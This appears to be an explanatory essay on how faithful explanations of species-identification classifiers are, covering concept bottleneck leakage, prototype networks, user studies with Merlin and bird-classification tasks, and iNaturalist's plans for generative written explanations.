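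In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-wide labels matched what people had recorded in individual photographs only about 82% of the time. When the researchers gave classifiers the recorded traits and no image, the best identified 37.5% of birds correctly, whereas bottleneck models that use the same 112 traits often exceed 70%. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because each photograph's trait labels came from one person and contain mistakes, and an image shows degrees of a trait that a yes-or-no label cannot record.

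Much of the extra information came from outside the relevant part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues trained models in which each trait score was based on only one small patch of the image, then tested how well a linear probe could identify the species from the scores. Accuracy was 72% with an ordinary network, 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. The smaller patches also made the traits harder to recognise, so reduced leakage explains only part of the fall.

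Even with small patches, a model trained on species-wide labels often scored body, wing and tail traits using evidence from the head. Training on labels for individual photographs shifted more of the evidence for body traits to the body, but the model still rarely found the tail or legs. This partly supports *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), which argues that researchers should test labels for individual photographs before concluding that concept bottleneck models cannot use the right parts.

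Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers for each trait as well as a score. Blurring the part of the bird that a trait describes lowered that trait's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the trait scores would have seen almost no reason for these changes.

Leakage also affects manual corrections. If the wing-bar score mainly reflects head shape, the second stage learns to treat a high score as evidence of a particular head shape. When a birder sets the score to 1 to report a wing bar, the model may still predict the right species, but it uses the correction mainly as evidence of that head shape.

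### Should a bottleneck leak?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of traits are incomplete. If two species differ only in a trait that nobody has listed, a model without leakage cannot separate them. Espinosa Zarlenga's solution is to keep the extra information but make sure that the model still responds properly to the named traits. The training loss includes an additional term:

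L_int = average of −log p(correct species, with all named traits set to their true values)

An independent bottleneck with only 22 traits identified 47.6% of the CUB-200 birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations and the new loss term identified 73.3%, and correcting its traits raised accuracy further. For each species, about 4.3 of this model's five most heavily weighted traits were also in the independent bottleneck's top five. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared about 4.5.

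This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond usefully to corrections. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because almost 26 percentage points of accuracy come from unnamed information. Even if the named traits have the largest weights, hundreds of smaller contributions can add up to more, and some of those could represent reeds. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem of neural networks, so the auditor still has to look for them in the usual ways.

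Other researchers try to keep the evidence tied to the traits. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) fixes in advance which traits count for each species, so the second stage cannot use irrelevant ones. The trait scores could still depend on the wrong part of the image. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) links each named trait to visual prototypes that people can check. According to Saralajew and colleagues, however, it treats each whole CUB-200 image as one part, so a prototype for "wing bar" cannot show that the evidence lies on the wing.

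### What these models cost

Prototype networks need only species labels, but a person still has to work out what each prototype means, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Bottlenecks need trait labels, and labelling 312 traits in each of CUB-200's 11,788 photographs took about 3.7 million judgements. A table with one row per species takes much less work, and floras and field guides already contain many of the entries, but it brings back the problem of traits that are not visible in the photograph.

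Both designs become difficult with tens of thousands of species. Ten prototypes for each of the 112,613 taxa in iNaturalist's January 2026 model would make 1.1 million. Viewing them for ten seconds each would take one person about 3,100 hours, and the work would have to be repeated for each new model. Two later designs, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, reduce the number by letting species share prototypes, but a shared prototype gives less information about why the model chose one species over another. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares both with ProtoPNet.

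A bottleneck with 17 yes-or-no traits could in theory distinguish 112,613 taxa, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Real traits overlap and are often hidden, so the model would need many more. A list that suits birds is also useless for mosses, so separate bottlenecks for each group, like iRecord's separate classifiers, would be more practical.

Elhadri and colleagues report that prototype models tend to be slower, harder to train and sensitive to random starting conditions, so training the same model twice can produce different explanations. They conclude that these models are not yet a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks.

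### Rudin's case and the case for ordinary networks

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the creators of ProtoPNet, is a leading advocate of models with built-in explanations. In a paper with Chen and colleagues, she argues that saliency maps and similar methods applied after training do not explain how a network reaches its decisions. ProtoPNet uses its similarity scores to classify an image, so an explanation based on those scores cannot contradict the calculation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds is comparable to that of ordinary networks. If an inspectable model is about as accurate, there is little reason to accept one that needs a separate explanation, which may be wrong.

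Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models got 3.4% of traits wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on an ordinary network, and people could directly correct the traits the bottlenecks predicted. But these error rates use species-wide labels, so they partly measure how well each model recognises the species.

The main weakness in Rudin's case is that the built-in explanation covers only the last steps. It shows exactly how a similarity of 6.499 or a wing-bar score of 0.2 affects the answer, but the network that produces those numbers from pixels is as opaque as any other. The experiments with compressed images and blurred parts show that the numbers may not measure what the pictures or names attached to them suggest. An auditor therefore has to test them with the same altered photographs and held-out sites that an ordinary classifier would need.

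Ordinary networks also have practical advantages. They already run in the apps people use, handle very long species lists, and need no trait labels. An outside auditor usually has to examine whatever model the app uses.

For a new project, the choice between a prototype model and an ordinary classifier probably depends on the number of classes. Sexing gazelles involves two classes and a few agreed field marks. The prototype model seems the better choice there, because it lost almost no accuracy and an ecologist can look through its influential prototypes in minutes and remove the ones that show habitat. Nobody could inspect the evidence that thoroughly for an app that covers 100,000 taxa, so it would be better to test an ordinary classifier on the species where a mistake matters most.

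## Giving explanations to the people who make the identification

Someone who photographs a bird with an identification app usually decides within seconds whether to accept the suggested name. An explanation shown with that name serves a different purpose from one made for an auditor, who has time to alter photographs and compare scores. It might help the user take a better photograph, learn the species' field marks, report a fault in the model or decide whether to trust the suggestion. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another.

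| Purpose | What the explanation has to do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to trust a suggestion | Help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones | Count the right and wrong suggestions people accept, with and without it |
| Taking a better photograph | Point to something the photographer can change | Have people retake the photograph, and compare the model's accuracy |
| Learning field marks | Describe the species correctly | Test people later without the app |
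| Reporting faults | Reflect what the model used | Apply the faithfulness tests described earlier |

People strictly need a faithful explanation only when they are reporting the classifier's faults. A field guide's drawing of a wing bar can teach them to recognise a warbler even though it has no connection with the classifier.

### What Merlin users wanted

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who work with it every day. Fourteen wanted explanations to help them identify birds on their own, seven to help them decide when to trust the app, and four to help them give it better photographs or recordings. Three, all with a strong background in AI, wanted explanations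 so that they could send the developers more useful feedback.

The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three real Merlin identifications, one right and two wrong:

- a heatmap over the user's photograph
- similar photographs from the training data
- a list of named traits, with numbers for how much each counted
- boxes matching parts of the bird to parts of other photographs, as in a prototype network

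Fourteen of the 20 users named the matched parts as a favourite, often because birders compare birds in a similar way. Many also liked the list of traits, but some found the numbers overwhelming, and several thought terms such as "long beak" were too general and wanted words birders use, such as "wingbar" and "rump". Similar photographs were easy to understand, but many users thought they added little to the example pictures Merlin already shows.

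Users disagreed most about heatmaps. Some found them intuitive, but ten complained that they were too coarse or uninformative, and users commonly remarked that the map just highlighted the bird. Others objected that a heatmap does not explain why a region matters. One user asked whether seeing a heatmap would make anyone take a different photograph.

The explanations were mock-ups that nobody used to identify a bird, so the study measured what users wanted, not what effect the explanations would have. One user thought a heatmap explained why Merlin had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, because the map did not highlight the white eyebrow that distinguishes a marsh wren. But the researchers had made the heatmap without access to the model. Although the user knew this and was probably describing how a real heatmap might help, people could interpret an unfaithful heatmap in a real app the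 same way.

What learners want can also conflict with what an auditor needs. Some users found prototypes that matched birds' feet uninteresting, since few species differ in their feet. Kim, Watkins and colleagues would therefore leave such prototypes out of the explanations and choose the rest with experts and users. This makes sense in a lesson on field marks, but if the model relies on the feet, or on the branch they are gripping, the edited explanation hides a fault that someone ought to report. An app could show the selected prototypes by default and the complete list on request.

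Two users worried that a convincing explanation for a wrong identification would make people more likely to believe the identification. Researchers have tested this in several experiments on identifying birds and dogs.

### Whether people notice wrong suggestions

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues showed people a bird photograph with a model's prediction and an explanation, but without the species' name, and asked whether the prediction was right. They recruited 50 participants online for each kind of explanation.

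| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heatmaps from a model that adds up evidence from small patches) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes arranged in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation, and with Grad-CAM they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. In a second task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct species. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong. Guessing would give 25%, so Grad-CAM hardly helped people correct the classifier's mistakes.

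Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. Their experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the species' names were removed. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that *HIVE* hid the models' similarity values and sorted the prototypes by class, so people did not see the process the models follow.

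Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, showed people a photograph of a dog with the classifier's predicted breed and confidence, and asked whether the breed was right. People who saw no explanation answered correctly 61.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% when a Grad-CAM map was added and 57.2% when three similar training photographs were added.

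A heatmap from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier also gave 61.7%. Any information the Grad-CAM maps contained about the classifier did not help people judge the predictions.

A third of these photographs contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier, and such alterations are unlikely in the field. On ordinary photographs, with results weighted to match the original dataset, people shown similar photographs did best and were right 82.9% of the time. A rule that accepted every prediction with a confidence of at least 50% was right 81.1% of the time, which was better than people shown heatmaps.

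### When most suggestions are right

Similar photographs can be misleading for birds too, because related species look alike. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested several kinds of explanation on bird photographs, with about 60 people for each. One group saw only the suggested species and a confidence score, another also saw similar photographs of that species, and a third saw similar photographs with boxes linking the patches the model had matched.

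Half of the suggestions in the test were wrong. Apps are usually more accurate, so the last column applies the same rates to a classifier that is right 85% of the time.

| Explanation | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions rejected | Accuracy when half are wrong | Accuracy when 15% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| Similar photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 86.8% |
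| Similar photographs with matched patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 81.1% |
| None; accept every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 50% | 85% |

People who saw similar photographs accepted about two-thirds of the wrong suggestions, compared with 59% for people who saw no explanation. People who saw matched patches accepted 47% and had the best overall accuracy in the experiment. But they also rejected more of the right suggestions. When only 15% of suggestions are wrong, those extra rejections outweigh the mistakes people catch, and matched patches give the lowest accuracy.

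At these rates, matched patches do better than no explanation only if the classifier is right less than about 76% of the time. This calculation assumes people would behave the same way if mistakes were rarer, but they might become less alert. It also weights both kinds of error equally. For a rare species, accepting a wrong suggestion may put a false record on a map, while rejecting a right one may only mean an expert has to look at the photograph.

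The three groups saw suggestions from different classifiers for different photographs, which could account for some of the differences. A fairer comparison is between two groups that used the same classifier and saw the same kind of explanation, but with the boxes hidden for one group. Accuracy was 65.7% without the boxes and 69.7% with them, so the boxes seem to have helped.

Showing people the alternatives can also help them notice mistakes. A person who sees five photographs of Caspian terns may not know that elegant terns look much the same. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared showing five examples of the suggested species with showing one example of each of the five likeliest species. The second method raised people's accuracy from 54.6% to 64.6% when half of the suggestions were again wrong. People rejected 49% of the wrong suggestions instead of 22%, but accepted only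 80% of the right ones instead of 91%.

The classifier in that experiment was normally right 88.6% of the time. At that accuracy, the same rates would give an accuracy of 83% when people saw examples of one species and 76% when they saw examples of five. Some of the lost accuracy may come from asking people only whether to accept the suggestion. Developers could instead let people choose among the five species and test whether that keeps the benefit of seeing the alternatives.

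Letting people control the model does not necessarily help. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, let people choose which patches of a bird photograph the model should use, then see whether its answer changed. The 18 participants, most of them graduate students in machine learning, were right 73.6% of the time with this control and 72.7% without it. In both cases they accepted about 40% of the wrong suggestions. The birds were mostly large and well centred, so redirecting the model may not have helped much. Redirecting it could be more useful for a small animal in a cluttered camera-trap image.

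### Two sparrows and six traits

The most informative recent experiment is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), by Bogani, Debole and colleagues. It includes a group with no AI help, and the model is right for eight of every ten photographs, which is closer to ordinary use. The 342 participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Along with the photograph, those with AI help saw either the model's answer alone, its answer with six traits marked as present or absent, or its answer with the same traits, which they could change to see whether the answer changed.

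| Help from the model | Accuracy on all photographs | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and traits | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable traits | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the rounded averages in the other columns and could be off by about five percentage points. The study found no significant differences between the groups on the photographs the model gets wrong, though the approximate figures suggest that people do better on these without the model, as one would expect if wrong answers mislead them.

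Both groups that saw traits did significantly better than people with no help, while the group that saw only the answer did not. But the effect of the explanations is the difference between people who saw the traits and people who saw only the answer, which is three or four percentage points and not statistically significant. People who saw only the answer were 79% accurate overall, about what they would have achieved by accepting every answer.

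Thirty of the 86 people who could edit the traits never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, a barely significant improvement over people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). However, the people who made edits may have been more careful to begin with, and the other groups still include their less careful members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that excluding the same kind of participant made no difference in a parallel experiment with fraudulent emails. That is a reasonable argument, but being careful may help more with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails.

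Bogani and colleagues also chose photographs in which all six traits were clearly visible and checked the trait labels by hand. A field app has to work with photographs that hide some traits, and with many more than two species.

### The request for saliency maps on iNaturalist

iNaturalist users have asked for explanations of their own. In the forum thread *Create computer vision model saliency maps*, a member asked for heatmaps that would show, among other things, which field marks the model uses to tell two species apart. The member could not build this independently because the model iNaturalist publishes is set up only to produce scores, not gradients. Occlusion and LIME need only scores, so somebody could try them on that model, but it covers just 500 species and may behave differently from the one in the app.

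A staff member replied that iNaturalist had briefly explored something similar years earlier, and that on a photograph of a painted lady butterfly, the map had marked the exact part of the wing the model was using. The staff member recalled that the feature had seemed like too much work and would have needed careful wording so that people understood that a model can focus on something specific and still be wrong. One attractive map is weak evidence that the feature would have worked well in general, and the reply does not mention any test of whether the map was faithful.

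Another participant got a simple version working on a photograph of two bears. It highlighted the face of one and the back and thighs of the other, and a forum member asked whether this would help anyone tell bear species apart. Merlin users had much the same complaint about heatmaps.

A user in the thread also reported that when people often photograph a flower with a distinctive butterfly on it, iNaturalist may suggest the butterfly even for pictures of the flower alone. This shortcut is plausible because the flower would appear in many of the butterfly's training photographs. An auditor could check for it by counting how often the model suggests the butterfly for photographs of the flower without insects. Photographs of other flowers from the same places and dates would serve as a control, since iNaturalist's location model might also favour a butterfly that is common there.

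A user can easily reject a butterfly suggestion when the picture has no butterfly. As with the tagged horses, a heatmap would be more useful when the butterfly is present and correctly named, because the user then has no other sign that the flower influenced the classification.

### The grant for written explanations

In June 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, to develop tools using generative AI. According to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*, iNaturalist planned a tool that would explain why its model suggests a species and how to tell similar species apart. The announcement implied that the tool would draw on identification tips in members' comments. iNaturalist aimed to have a working demonstration by the end of 2025.

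Many members protested. Some objected to the energy and water that generative AI uses, and others expected it to produce false information about species. Some also feared that it would devalue the work of taxonomists, and some said they would delete their accounts. The next day, iNaturalist promised to drop the demonstration if it proved unhelpful, reduced data quality or had an outsized environmental impact.

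In the forum post *What is this - iNaturalist and generative AI?*, Loarie apologised for how iNaturalist had communicated the plan and wrote that the grant required only a demonstration, which would probably use a large language model in some way. Loarie added that the team was considering an opt-out. An earlier demonstration, funded by a Microsoft grant, combined images and language. iNaturalist never added it to the site, but what the team learned led to a feature called Photo Similarity. The work on written explanations could similarly lead to something other than what the announcement described.

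### Why a true description may not explain the suggestion

The announcement promised both an account of why the model suggests a species and advice on telling similar species apart. Experts' comments can supply the advice, but they contain no information about the model's calculations. A simple version of such a tool works in two steps:

name = classifier(photograph, weights)

text = writer(name, comments)

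The classifier's weights affect the text only through the species name it gives. Suppose one classifier identifies a warbler from its wing bar and another from the reeds behind it. If both name species A, the user gets the same text about a pale wing bar, although only one classifier used the bar. The text would also fail the randomisation check for saliency maps, because it would not change if the classifier's weights were replaced with random numbers and it happened to give the same name.

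A language model that also received the photograph could check whether a wing bar is visible. This could be a useful second opinion, but the language model would still have no access to what the classifier computed. To explain the classifier, the text would have to be based on measurements of it, such as how much its score falls when someone paints out the bar.

Even so, text that is independent of the classifier can help people notice mistakes. Suppose a photo shows a bird of species B in reeds, and the classifier wrongly suggests species A because of the reeds. The user reads an accurate tip to look for a pale wing bar, finds none, and rejects the suggestion. A faithful explanation would reveal that the classifier relied on the reeds, which is more useful to the developer but does not identify the bird for the user.

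Members' comments could also provide the precise vocabulary that Merlin users found lacking in the lists of traits. The main problem is how an app presents the text. The heading "How to recognise species A" would be accurate, but "Why we suggested species A" would lead people to think that the classifier had checked the wing bar. They might then count the description as further evidence for the name, even if the bar is hidden in their photograph.

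Wrong written explanations could do lasting harm to learners' identification skills. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately wrong or misleading explanations made people less accurate at classifying birds, especially people without expertise. In another experiment, wrong written explanations made people less accurate at identifying architectural styles, both while they had AI help and when they later worked alone. A trial of written tips for field identification should therefore test people again after taking the tips away.

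### Mistakes by general-purpose models

Using a general-purpose model to name the species as well as write the text adds another source of error. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) reports on a study in Colombia by Gustavo Nicolas Paez Salamanca that began with camera-trap images. In one case, a general-purpose system identified a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*, as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a mammal not known to live in Colombia. The system had received the location and a description of the animal's posture, face and tail. A porcupine that taxonomists recognised as a distinct species only in 2025 was given an older name still common in public sources.

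These are individual cases, so Paez Salamanca also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrates from Colombia. The model named the right species for 9.5% of them. Its accuracy was about 17–19% for mammals and reptiles and below 5% for amphibians, birds and fishes.

The test was demanding because the model had to name a species for every photograph. GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model, and newer ones may do better, although Kyoseva reports that other systems showed similar patterns. The test also did not measure how well a language model would describe a species whose name it already has, which is closer to what iNaturalist proposed. A model could fail to recognise a frog in a photograph and still accurately summarise experts' comments about that frog.

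The pattern of GPT-5.2's errors may still matter for written tips. The model generally did worse on species with fewer public photographs and on those described recently. These species probably also have fewer expert comments, so a language model would have the least material for the tips users most need. Paez Salamanca recommends checking suggested names against current classifications and known ranges, sending uncertain or important records to specialists, and letting the system decline to answer. A tool for written tips could similarly link each field mark to its source comment and show no text when there are too few comments.
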